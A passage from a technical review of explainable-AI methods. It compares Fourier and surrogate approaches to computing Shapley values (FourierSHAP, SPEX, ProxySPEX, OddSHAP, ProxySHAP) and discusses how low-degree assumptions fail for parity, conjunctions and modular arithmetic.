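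Gorji and colleagues then compared the resulting Shapley values with those from KernelSHAP as a reference, using 10 to 40 explained inputs and 10 to 40 background rows. KernelSHAP runs the model on sampled sets of features and fits an additive function to the results. With enough samples, it converges to the exact values. For Entacmaea, the researchers also computed the values for ten inputs with the original exponential formula, and both the Fourier method and KernelSHAP matched these values.

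FourierSHAP was between 10 and 10,000 times faster than LinRegSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP with less random error. On the two networks, it was 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLIFT and more accurate. Unlike FourierSHAP, DeepLIFT needs access to the network's internal activations, because it passes contributions backwards through the layers.

FastSHAP came closer to matching FourierSHAP. It trains a second network to output Shapley values directly, so it also needs a large computation once and then explains each input quickly. At similar speeds, FourierSHAP was more accurate on three of the four models. Making the FastSHAP network larger didn't reliably improve its accuracy, whereas raising k predictably made FourierSHAP more accurate but slower. FastSHAP also has to be retrained for every background dataset. On the SGEMM network, training one size of FastSHAP for four backgrounds took between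 six and ten hours in total. A Fourier approximation can be reused with any background because it describes the model itself.

These tests are weaker evidence that training makes Shapley values tractable than their feature counts suggest. With 13 features, one can run the network on every input. The only model with too many original variables for this is the avGFP ensemble, which consists of trees.

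The other two feature counts are large because of the encoding. GB1 records which of 20 amino acids occupies each of four sites, and this was encoded as 80 yes-or-no features. If each site counts as one feature, there are 16 possible sets of features. Counting SGEMM's features the same way gives 16,384 sets, so an exact calculation runs a small network 16,384 times for each background row. That is slow for many explanations but feasible for a few.

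Splitting the variables also changes what the Shapley values describe. A hybrid of two encoded proteins can have two amino acids at one site, or none, so the method evaluates the model on proteins that can't exist. It also gives separate values to "site 1 is alanine" and "site 1 is glycine" instead of one value to site 1.

The SGEMM network is therefore the only neural network in these tests with too many two-valued inputs to list. Its success is encouraging, but the network is small and built for tabular data.

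### Fit on uniform inputs and error in the explanation

If the explained inputs and the missing values are both uniformly random, a good fit does carry over to the Shapley values. A missing product of degree k contributes only 1/k of its coefficient to each of its features. So if the approximation omits 1 per cent of a network's squared weight, all of it above degree three, the typical error in a Shapley value is at most

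√0.01 / 4 = 0.025,

for a network whose squared output averages 1. This supports the proposal, because low-degree concentration is more than enough for accurate Shapley values on average.

A guarantee that holds for every input is much weaker. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* proves an error bound equal to the square root of the missing weight times a factor that grows with the number of omitted products. For 40 uniform features, a cut-off at degree three and the same 1 per cent of weight missing, this bound exceeds 3,000, which is useless for an output of size 1.

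An approximation that is accurate on uniform inputs can still give the wrong Shapley values with real background data, because the hybrids may all lie in a region that uniform sampling almost never reaches. Suppose a model returns x11, except that it returns x12 when x1 to x10 are all 1. On uniform inputs the exception applies once in 1,024 cases, so the one-term approximation x11 has an R² of 0.998. If those ten features equal 1 in the explained input and in every background row, all the hybrids fall under the exception, and the approximation assigns all the credit to x11 when it belongs to x12.

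Encoded categories have a milder form of this problem. A uniformly random input for GB1 has about 40 of its 80 features switched on, whereas a real protein has four and a hybrid of two proteins has at most eight. For SGEMM, fewer than one in 100,000 random inputs is a valid combination of settings. An R² measured on random inputs is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the explanations of real inputs are.

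Gorji and colleagues' comparison with KernelSHAP partly answers this objection, because it uses background rows from the datasets and measures the error in the Shapley values themselves. Someone applying the method to a new network would need to repeat that check on some of their own inputs. The method covers only what the paper calls interventional SHAP values, where missing features come from the background regardless of the features that are kept. Gorji and colleagues leave conditional values, which account for the correlations between features, to future work.

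### Speed over many explanations

Sampling makes it feasible to compute a single explanation without relying on spectral bias. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019), plain sampling took about 800,000 iterations per input to converge for a network that reads 200-letter DNA sequences. Explaining 50 inputs took 45 minutes, or 54 seconds each. This is fast enough for a researcher with 50 sequences but too slow for one with a million.

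Gorji and colleagues make a strong case for using FourierSHAP to compute large numbers of explanations. To explain 400 inputs against 400 background rows on the SGEMM network, KernelSHAP took 265 seconds and FourierSHAP took 0.213 seconds. At those rates, 100 million explanations would take KernelSHAP about two years and FourierSHAP about 15 hours. The researchers have industrial systems of this size in mind. With the same computing time, FourierSHAP could also use a much larger background dataset, which is often impractical with KernelSHAP. In the main experiments, the researchers kept the background datasets small because KernelSHAP and LinRegSHAP became too slow with larger ones.

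The 0.213 seconds doesn't include the time to find the Fourier terms, which is done once. If that took ten minutes, FourierSHAP would become faster overall than KernelSHAP after about 900 explanations.

KernelSHAP's default settings also give more precision than many users need. On the GB1 forest, using a tenth of the default number of samples, roughly 200 sets of features, gave an R² of 0.991 against the converged values and cut the time from 19.5 to 5.4 seconds. Low degree probably helps KernelSHAP too, since an additive function fits a low-degree model better. Even if KernelSHAP ran four times faster on SGEMM, FourierSHAP would still be hundreds of times faster.

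FourierSHAP is fast, but its error depends on the terms left out, so users can reduce it only by recovering more of them. KernelSHAP's values get closer to the truth as the number of samples grows, whatever the model. If a network has millions of terms of similar size, FourierSHAP's calculation for each input also becomes slow.

### Similar methods

In *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025) also compute a sparse Fourier transform once and reuse it, here to explain models that predict how well guide RNAs work, how cells repair DNA and how mutations affect proteins. Their method explained predictions orders of magnitude faster than existing methods and also recovered interactions among several positions. Biologists often want explanations for thousands of sequences to find general patterns, so the one-off computation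 is easier to justify here than for a single medical scan.

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* avoids splitting categories by using an expansion for features with several values. It tests this on a three-layer network that predicts strokes from the records of 4,795 patients. The approximation uses products of at most three features, chosen by how strongly they correlate with the network's predictions. Once it was built, explaining each of eight age groups took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 8 to 10 minutes for KernelSHAP. The two methods mostly agreed on which features mattered in each group, though averages over a group can agree even when individual explanations differ. Here too, one could list every set of features, since there are only about ten original variables.

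In the same test, the fast method reproduced a misleading explanation. In the three youngest groups, both methods ranked "ever married" as the most influential feature, although none of these patients had had a stroke. The paper attributes this to unbalanced data and to the close correlation between marriage and age.

Structures other than low Fourier degree can also make Shapley values fast to compute. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, approximate a model near one input by a tensor network, which represents a large table of coefficients as a chain or web of small ones. The computation time depends on how large these small tables must be. The parity of all n features has the highest possible degree, but it is a product of n separate factors, so the smallest tables are enough. A model's Shapley values could therefore be fast to compute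 this way even if its training had not favoured low degree.

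## Tests on language models with parts of the input masked

FourierSHAP approximates a model once and reuses the approximation for every input, which requires a fixed list of features. Language model prompts have no such list because they differ in length and wording, so researchers approximate each prompt's value function separately. They mask random parts of the prompt, record the model's output each time, and fit a sparse, low-degree function, called a surrogate, to the results. They measure the surrogate's faithfulness by its R² on new random masks, where 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average output.

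*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) checked the assumption on inputs with about 20 features, which have only about a million masks, few enough to compute every coefficient. For two BERT models and a tree-based cancer classifier, a few thousand coefficients gave an R² close to 1, and low-degree coefficients accounted for most of the fit in nearly all cases. The paper used the expansion into AND interactions, which is sensitive to noise. An interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if the errors in those outputs are independent, the typical error in the result is 32 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages outputs, which shrinks such errors. SPEX, a later method from the same group, uses the Fourier expansion for this reason.

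### How SPEX finds the large terms

Suppose a text has four words, and we run the model only on the four masks that treat words 1 and 2 alike and words 3 and 4 alike. On each of these masks, the Fourier terms for {1}, {2}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} have the same value, so we can't tell them apart. A Fourier transform of the four outputs therefore gives four numbers, each the sum of four of the original 16 coefficients. SPEX does the same on a larger scale, using 2^8 = 256 masks to get 256 sums, each over a random-looking group of coefficients. If the value function is sparse, many groups contain only one large coefficient.

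To identify the dominant term in a group, SPEX runs the same masks again with some words switched from kept to masked or the reverse. If we switch word 1 in all four masks of the example, every term that contains word 1 changes sign and the others stay the same. So if a group's sum changes sign, its dominant term must contain word 1. SPEX switches a chosen set of words in each rerun, because testing 100 words one at a time would take 100 reruns. A change of sign then shows that the dominant term contains an odd number of the words in that set.

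The sets come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code that engineers use to repair damaged digital messages. For 100 words, a valid message consists of 100 bits that mark the words in a term, followed by 40 bits that record whether the term has an odd or even overlap with each set. Any two valid messages differ in at least 11 places, so a decoder can repair up to five errors. SPEX observes only the last 40 bits, some of them wrongly because of the smaller coefficients in the group. It fills in zeros for the first 100 and lets the decoder repair the result. Each word in the true term then counts as one error, so recovery is certain if

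number of words in the term + number of misread bits ≤ 5.

The decoder can recover a three-word term despite two misread bits, but it can recover a five-word term only if every bit is read correctly. Kang and colleagues improve on this by also trying the most likely corrections of doubtful bits. But the decoder never returns a term with more than five words, so SPEX partly enforces the low degree it assumes.

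SPEX repeats the procedure with three different groupings. Once it has identified a term, it subtracts that term from every group that contains it, which may leave another group with a single large coefficient. The approximate number of model runs is

3 · 2^8 · 5 · log₂(n),

or about 25,500 for 100 features. The exact number in the experiments was 31,488, because the code needs 40 shifts at this length and SPEX also uses the unshifted masks. For 1,000 to 2,000 features it was 43,008. By comparison, 100 features have 79 million products of degree five or less. But SPEX has to repeat all these runs for every new prompt.

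### How well the surrogates predict the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. For 160 film reviews, a small BERT-type model called DistilBERT scored the sentiment, and the features were words. The other two tasks used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as features, and DROP requires counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, with words as features. For these tasks, the value function measured how likely the model was to give its original answer after masking. The researchers tested each surrogate on 10,000 random masks per input. This table compares SPEX with the best method that scores features singly:

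| Task | Features | R², single features | R², SPEX | Terms in the SPEX surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 | 118 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP | 128–255 words | 0.43 | 0.67 | 59 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.44 | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | 73 |

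The paper reports a gain of about 20 per cent, but the gain ranged from 0.04 to 0.49 across all lengths and tasks. On short inputs, methods that list every pair or triple of features did about as well as SPEX and sometimes slightly better, but they become too slow as inputs get longer.

We can also use these figures to estimate degree. Different Fourier terms are uncorrelated over random masks, so the best surrogate of degree d has an R² equal to the share of the non-constant squared weight at degree d or below. Kang and colleagues fitted such surrogates, under the name Faith-Banzhaf, to inputs with 8 to 15 features:

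| Task | Up to degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 | Up to degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |

The sentiment model fits the low-degree assumption very well. The question-answering model has about 16 per cent of its weight above degree four, even though its inputs have at most 15 sentences. This makes sense because an answer that combines several facts can depend on several sentences at once. So the degree of a value function depends on the task as well as how the model was trained.

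The evidence is weaker for long inputs. SPEX surrogates have degree five at most, so the weight above degree five can't exceed 1 − R². That limit is 13 per cent for film reviews of 64 to 127 words and 52 per cent for DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. The missing weight for the DROP passages could consist of a few high-degree terms or thousands of tiny pairs. As inputs get longer, SPEX recovers fewer terms and R² usually falls too. This suggests that SPEX misses more terms on long inputs, rather than that long inputs have simpler value functions.

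Kang and colleagues also checked whether the interactions SPEX finds make sense to people. Human annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question, and SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched these sentences better than competing methods' interactions did. In one 128-sentence example, SPEX's strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

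Another case study used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini got the answer wrong 92 per cent of the time. SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The model may have been answering the familiar version of the puzzle, but the interaction doesn't establish this, because it shows which words matter jointly but not why.

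### Large terms and their subsets

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* reduces the number by using a pattern in the spectra that SPEX recovers: when a term with several features is large, the terms for subsets of those features are usually large too. To measure this, the paper takes each of the k largest terms, drops one feature at a time, and calculates the fraction of the resulting sets that are also among the k largest. The average of this fraction over the k terms, called the subset rate, was above 80 per cent for every k tested in 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task.

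An 80 per cent rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the constant term counts as 100 per cent by definition, and so does every single-word term if the constant is on the list. For example, a list of 100 terms with the constant, 60 single words and 39 pairs would have a rate of 80.5 per cent even if only one word of each pair were also on the list. The paper also reports a stricter measure, the share of terms for which every subset is on the list. This share was lower and fell as k grew, but it remained high.

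SPEX may also inflate the rate. Its decoder tolerates fewer misread bits for larger terms, so it is more likely to miss an isolated five-word term than a single word, and it can't return a six-word term at all. But the researchers kept adding masks until R² exceeded 0.9, so the missing terms account for less than a tenth of the variance.

A high subset rate also doesn't show that the model built its larger interactions from smaller ones, as happens when a model learns a staircase function. Suppose five words affect the output only when all five are present. The Fourier expansion of this AND function has 32 terms of equal size, one for every subset of the five words, so its subset rate is 100 per cent. We should expect a hierarchy like this whenever masking any word of a phrase destroys the phrase's effect.

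Whatever its cause, the hierarchy makes the terms easier to find. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits boosted trees to the outputs, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before. A tree grows greedily, so it first splits on a word that matters by itself and then on words that matter in combination with it. ProxySPEX then computes the exact Fourier expansion of the trees, as FourierSHAP does for tree ensembles, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full expansion.

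ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX to produce equally faithful surrogates. It was only about three times faster with DistilBERT and five times faster with the image–text model CLIP, partly because fitting the trees takes time. On inputs with 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 per cent higher than that of a single-feature method, and it kept improving with more runs after that method had stopped.

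The trees' success on real prompts is also evidence for the hierarchy, and this evidence doesn't depend on SPEX's decoder. On film reviews, boosted trees predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs better than random forests and small neural networks did. The trees did badly in a simulation with ten random five-feature terms and no terms for their subsets, because no single feature had an effect that could guide the first split.

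### Searching the surrogate for influential features

Once a surrogate has only a few hundred terms, one can search it for the features whose removal changes the output most. This search is NP-hard in general, even at degree two. ProxySPEX turns it into an integer program, a type of optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables for which fast general-purpose solvers exist:

1. Rewrite the surrogate as a weighted sum of AND terms.
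2. Introduce a variable for each feature, equal to 1 if the feature stays, and a variable for each AND term.
3. Add constraints that force an AND variable to be 1 exactly when all its features stay.
4. Maximise or minimise the weighted sum while keeping a fixed number of features.

A term of degree five has 32 subsets, so 200 such terms need at most 6,400 variables. According to the paper, the solver's running time was negligible compared with the language model's. The worst-case hardness didn't matter in these experiments, which is encouraging for finding small relevant sets as well as Shapley values. The solution is optimal for the surrogate but not necessarily for the model. In tests on the actual model, masking the chosen features changed the output over 20 per cent more than masking features chosen by a single-feature method.

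They also applied the method to a model's internal parts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each layer has 32 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers took three layers at a time and treated their 96 heads as features. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with some heads switched off. They measured this accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours, then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep.

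On 111 other questions, the models that ProxySPEX pruned were more accurate than those pruned by a single-feature method or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets. This held for early, middle and late layers. The pruning comparison is a stronger test than R² alone, because the researchers ran the model with exactly the heads that the surrogate had selected. Interactions between heads also accounted for a larger share of the surrogate's weight in later layers, especially interactions within the same layer. But heads are parts of the network, so these results don't measure the model's degree as a function of its inputs.

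### Why even-degree terms drop out of Shapley values

For Shapley values, a surrogate can ignore half of the spectrum. Take any order in which features are revealed, and its reverse. If the features in S come before feature i in the first order, then all features outside S except i come before it in the second. Let f be the value function, and write S^c for the features outside S. Feature i contributes

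f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) in the first order, and
f(S^c) − f((S ∪ {i})^c) in the second.

If f has the same value on each set as on its complement, the second line is the negative of the first. The two contributions cancel, and so do those of all other pairs of orders. Swapping kept and masked features changes the sign of odd-degree Fourier terms and leaves even-degree terms unchanged, so even-degree terms contribute nothing to Shapley values.

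This applies to the terms of the value function, not those of the network. If a network computes x1x2 and missing features are replaced with random values, the value function at (1, 1) is 1 when both features are kept and 0 otherwise. Its expansion over masks contains single-feature terms of size ¼, which give each feature its Shapley value of ½.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use this property to explain why a popular trick works. Many Shapley methods run the model on each random mask and also on its complement. Half the difference between the two outputs contains only the odd-degree terms, so the irrelevant part of the function can't disturb the estimate. Their own method, OddSHAP, has three steps:

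1. Run the model on random masks and their complements.
2. Fit boosted trees, and use ProxySPEX to choose the most important odd-degree terms.
3. Discard the trees' coefficients, and estimate new ones for these terms and for all single features by a weighted regression on the model's outputs.

The third step, a regression, avoids the error that comes from relying on the trees. Its weights and constraints guarantee exact Shapley values if it uses every possible mask, whichever interactions the trees chose. A bad choice makes OddSHAP less accurate for a given number of runs, but the error still vanishes as the number of runs grows. FourierSHAP and ProxySPEX lack this guarantee because they compute Shapley values from the surrogate itself. The regression also forces the surrogate to match the model on the unmasked and fully masked inputs.

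Fumagalli and colleagues compared the methods on eight value functions, with 30 predictions for each and about 100 model runs per feature. Two of the value functions came from neural networks, and the other six came from boosted trees. The table gives mean squared errors in the Shapley values relative to OddSHAP's:

| Method | DistilBERT, 14 tokens | Vision transformer, 16 image regions | Trees on crime data, 101 features |
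|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RegressionMSR (trees with a correction) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4 |
| LeverageSHAP (regression, no interactions) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6 |
| Boosted trees alone | 8 | 3.5 | 41 |
| FourierSHAP | 410 | 380 | 1,500 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on both neural networks. LeverageSHAP, which uses no interactions, beat the uncorrected trees in all three columns. At this number of runs, whether a method converges to the right answer mattered more than whether it models interactions. FourierSHAP did poorly here but succeeded on small tabular networks, where it could use many more runs and use the same runs for many explanations. Its result here shows that a sparse Fourier search is a bad way to explain a single input with about 1,500 runs.

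### High-degree terms in masked transformers

The same comparison included a method that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. Its mean squared error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on a tree-based cancer classifier, but about 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT and about 40 times on the vision transformer. Fumagalli and colleagues then used SPEX with 100,000 samples to estimate how much squared weight each model has at each degree. The tree models had almost none beyond degree five, while both neural networks had a substantial amount. According to the proposal, training by gradient descent favours low degree, but here the low-degree models were the trees, which aren't trained by gradient descent on weights.

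This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' result that terms of degree four or less account for practically all the weight in DistilBERT's value functions on short reviews. The two experiments used different texts and may have masked them differently. The standards of accuracy also differ. If terms above degree four held half a per cent of the weight, they would not show up in an R² rounded to two decimals, but they could still be the main source of error for a method whose other errors are tiny. Someone who only wants to know which three words matter most can ignore them.

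### Correcting a surrogate by sampling

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct the surrogate in a different way. Their method, ProxySHAP, estimates Shapley interactions, which extend Shapley values from single features to groups. These are linear in the value function, so

interaction in the model = interaction in the surrogate + interaction in the residual,

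where the residual is the model's output minus the surrogate's. ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly from boosted trees and estimates the second from the masks it has already run. It doesn't need the Fourier expansion, whose cost can grow as 4^d for trees of depth d. Its own formula takes one pass over the leaves for each interaction and is orders of magnitude faster.

The correction removes the surrogate's bias but adds random error. For single features, the bound on the variance grows only with the logarithm of n. For interactions among k features, it grows as

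n^(k−1) / number of masks.

With 100 features, the numerator is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples, so correcting triples is worthwhile only with far more than 10,000 runs. Otherwise, the correction can make the estimate worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. (Their variance theorem doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP, which uses the same masks for the surrogate and the correction, but its predictions agree with their experiments.)

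On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX with few runs and more accurate than KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, with many runs. Many of the explained models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree surrogate, but Thies and colleagues report that the advantage remained for neural networks. They also explained CLIP's output on 200 image–text pairs, with 60 to 72 features each. ProxySHAP without the correction gave the best results on these pairs, and adding the correction took about ten times as long without improving them.

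These results make exact low degree less important for computing relevance. OddSHAP and ProxySHAP need fewer runs when a few interactions explain most of the output, but they can still converge to the right answer when the rest of the spectrum is large, provided that ProxySHAP uses its correction. This applies only to Shapley-type scores, because the integer program that selects small sets of features has no comparable correction.

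### From theorems about inputs to tests on masks

Besides Yang and Salman's theorems, *ProxySPEX* cites Hahn and Rofin's work on transformers and the experiments of Abbe and colleagues in support of low degree. All this work concerns ordinary rather than masked inputs, so it is only indirect evidence about value functions. The theorems would still be true if the value functions had high degree, so finding that they have low degree doesn't confirm that the theorems explain the behavior of trained language models.

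Randomly masked texts also differ greatly from the complete text, which is the only version the user submitted and the one they want explained. A random mask of a 100-word text keeps between 35 and 65 words 99.8 per cent of the time. The chance that even one of 10,000 test masks keeps 75 or more words is about 0.3 per cent. If the model does something unusual when nearly all the words are present, R² will practically never reflect it. For example, we could add any number to the model's output for the complete text, and the surrogate's measured R² would stay the same.

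This matters for Shapley values because they give equal weight to every stage of revealing the features. For a 100-word input, about 70 per cent of the steps start with fewer than 35 or more than 65 words revealed. The weighting can make a large difference. When Kang and colleagues used estimated Shapley values as a surrogate for film reviews of 64 to 127 words, the R² on random masks was −1.17, much worse than guessing the average. Shapley values aren't meant to predict the model's output on random masks, so the low score isn't a fault in them. But it does mean that a surrogate's high R² is little evidence that its Shapley values are accurate. Removal tests use inputs closer to the user's, since they mask only a few chosen features and then run the model.

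One could test degree directly, without SPEX's decoder, by measuring noise sensitivity over masks. This would mean running the model on many random masks and on copies in which each word switches between kept and masked with probability η. For η = 0.1, the correlation between the two outputs is 0.8 for a degree-one function, 0.33 for degree five and 0.01 for degree twenty. Repeating the test with several values of η would show roughly how the weight divides between low and high degrees. A few thousand pairs would be enough for a useful estimate, even for a text of 1,000 words. To test the explanations, one would also have to run the model on masks that keep almost everything, and compare estimated Shapley values with exact ones on short inputs, as Fumagalli and colleagues did.

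One could connect the theorems with the masking experiments by measuring both functions in the same network. A small transformer that reads 12 bits has 4,096 possible inputs, or 3^12 = 531,441 if each position can also hold a mask token. Running the network on all 531,441 would give the network's own expansion and the value function of every input. Doing this before and after training would show whether gradient descent lowers the degree of either function, and whether the two degrees tend to be low together.

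## Trained networks that rely on high-degree features

Gradient descent can also produce networks whose decisions have almost no weight at low degree. Most known cases are small networks that learned parity or arithmetic. The relevant features are often easy to find in these networks, but some measures of relevance miss them completely.

### Networks that learned a parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the product of k unknown bits out of n, with n set to 10, 20 or 30 and k to 2, 3 or 4. The architectures included two-layer networks, single neurons with oscillating activation functions, and small transformers. In every setting, given a suitable learning rate, at least 5 of 25 random starts reached 100 per cent accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps. Transformers and the narrowest networks also needed batches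 of at least 16 examples. A network that passes this test almost certainly has more than 99.8 per cent of its decision's squared weight at degree k.

Accuracy usually stayed near chance for most of training and then rose abruptly. Despite the abrupt rise, training did not behave like a random search, in which some runs would finish unusually early. No run did so in a million trials.

The gradient explains this. One example is a single ReLU neuron with 31 inputs, all its weights equal to 1, and a target that is the parity of four of the inputs. As in Shoshani and Shamir's proof, the average gradient for each weight is essentially a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's threshold function. This coefficient has degree three and size 0.0025 for a relevant input, and degree five and size 0.00028 for an irrelevant one. Random error in the gradient is about 0.06 in a batch of 128 examples, so a single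 step can't distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. But over many steps the errors average out, and the relevant weights grow while accuracy is still at chance.

The number of steps grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k, and even faster for larger n, so direct training soon becomes impractical. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sums of up to 20 products, all of the same degree. Training converged only up to degree five, which took many times longer than lower degrees. Direct training on random bits can therefore produce functions with no weight at degrees one to three, but an explanation method could still treat the degrees reached in these experiments as low.

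### Finding the bits of a parity

Suppose a network computes the parity of 4 bits out of 30. Its coefficients of degree one to three are all zero, so its best degree-three surrogate is a constant, which assigns every feature an influence and a Shapley value of zero. But each of the four bits has influence 1 in the network, and its Shapley value is a quarter of the decision. Running the network 31 times, on one input and on the 30 inputs that differ from it in a single bit, identifies all four.

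A search for a δ-relevant set that adds features one at a time can still fail, as Anchors can on a parity of two features. The probability stays at ½ until the set contains all four relevant bits, so nothing guides the search through the 27,405 possible sets of four. Starting with every feature fixed and freeing one at a time works well, because freeing a relevant bit immediately lowers the probability from 1 to ½.

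For methods that mask parts of one input, the result depends on what replaces the masked bits. With random replacements, the value function is an AND of the four bits, so it has single-bit terms that boosted trees can use to start their search. If the method flips each masked bit instead, the value function is a parity whose only term has degree four, so the trees have no single-bit terms to start from.

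### A conjunction of 20 features

Rare rules cause the opposite problem. Consider a network that returns +1 unless 20 given features are all present, in which case it returns −1. Flipping one of these features changes the decision only when the other 19 are present, so for uniformly random inputs

influence of each feature = 2^(−19) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁶,
variance of the decision = 4 · 2^(−20) · (1 − 2^(−20)) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

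The variance is the total squared weight of the non-constant terms, so the tail weight above any degree is less than four in a million. Under Haris and colleagues' definition, which counts the constant term, this network is concentrated at every degree. But 98 per cent of its non-constant weight lies above degree five, and the average degree of that weight is 10.

Random sampling will usually miss the rule. The chance that 100,000 random inputs include one with all 20 features is about 9 per cent. If we flip one of the features on each of 2,400 random inputs, the chance of seeing any change in the output is about 0.5 per cent. The resulting estimate of zero influence is already accurate to within a few millionths, so a more precise estimate would hardly help. Someone whose input has all 20 features needs a measure other than influence.

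On that input, removing any one of the 20 features changes the output from −1 to +1. Their Shapley values are about −0.1 each and add up to −2, the difference between this output and the average output. A surrogate fitted to random inputs will normally be constant and so assign every feature a value of zero.

Sampling around the input itself can detect the 20 features. When we reveal features in a random order and randomise those not yet revealed, each measurement for one of the 20 is −2 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise. After 100 orders, the chance of having seen no effect from a given one of the 20 is 0.6 per cent.

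As with any AND whose features are all present, a δ-relevant set for δ above ½ must contain all 20 features. A search that removes features finds this set easily, but one that adds features gets almost no signal at first, because holding one feature fixed raises the probability of preserving the decision from one in a million to two in a million.

This calculation is about a function, not a trained network. Lintilhac and Shaikh say such functions matter in practice because a self-driving car may have to act on a conjunction of many conditions, such as weather, visibility and traffic signals. They suggest that networks generalise least reliably on decisions like these unless the networks compute intermediate steps. But their theorem covers only functions with no more Fourier terms than inputs, and the conjunction of 20 features has over a million.

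### Modular addition

The degree of a function also depends on how its inputs are written. In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to give the remainder of a + b after division by p, as when adding hours on a clock. A perfect score for the answer c, equal to 1 if c is right and 0 if it is wrong, is

(1/p) · Σ from k = 0 to p − 1 of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

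Each term is a wave that repeats k times around the clock. In an expansion built from such waves (a cyclic Fourier expansion), only p of the p² coefficients are nonzero. If each number counts as one feature, the degree is two.

Small transformers can learn this task, often long after they have fitted their training examples. Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023 and found that it relied on a few of these waves. Haris and colleagues report that rewarding noise stability during training made transformers generalise about 35 per cent sooner on modular addition and sparse parity.

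The result is very different when the inputs are binary digits. Suppose a and b are numbers from 0 to 127, each written with seven binary digits, and the network must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 3. Changing one digit changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of three, so the answer changes on every input. All 14 digits therefore have influence 1.

We can also work out the degree, because changing a digit shifts the wave by a third of a cycle in one direction or the other. When we write the wave as a polynomial in that digit, the part that contains the digit has three-quarters of the squared weight. This holds for all 14 digits, so taken over the three possible answers, the weight is spread over degrees like the number of heads in 14 tosses of a coin that lands heads three times out of four. The average degree is 10.5, and only 0.2 per cent of the weight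 is at degree five or below.

A surrogate of degree five in the digits would be almost useless for this network, though flipping digits would still show that all of them matter. Treating each number as a single feature makes the function sparse and of degree two, but leaves only the question of whether the answer depends on both numbers. Using a simple expansion requires knowing which encoding makes the function simple, and that encoding may not have the features a user is asking about.

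### Learning parity in written steps

Large parities become much easier to learn when a transformer outputs intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, break the parity of eight bits into seven products of two values. The transformer multiplies the bits in pairs, then multiplies the four results in pairs, then multiplies the last two. Each product has degree two in its inputs, but the final one has degree eight in the original bits.

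Kim and Suzuki prove that a simplified one-layer transformer learns every step of computing parity in a single gradient update if it is given the correct intermediate values during training. Without those values, parity is known to be hard to learn, and they extend that result to finite training sets.

The advantage comes from the strength of the training signal. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that for an interaction among r values in a sequence of m positions, the signal shrinks as m^(−r), and the number of examples needed grows as

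m^(2(r−1)), up to a logarithmic factor.

For 100 positions, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for a product of two values and a million million for a product of four.

Lintilhac and Shaikh derive upper bounds on a network's error on parity. The bound grows linearly with the input length when the network writes out its steps and exponentially when it answers directly. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't prove that answering directly is worse. Both bounds also assume that the learner finds a solution at least as small and as insensitive to weight changes as one the researchers built by hand.

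Written steps also have a weakness, because errors accumulate along the chain, as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) points out. If each step in a 50-bit parity has a 1 per cent chance of flipping the running result, the final answer is right only 68 per cent of the time.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied how a model learns to write such steps. They trained transformers on 50-bit parity. A quarter of the training examples showed all the intermediate results, and the rest gave only the answer. When the models gave their most likely response, they answered immediately and did no better than chance, even after about ten million examples. When the researchers sampled responses at random, the models wrote out the steps a quarter of the time, and those answers were right.

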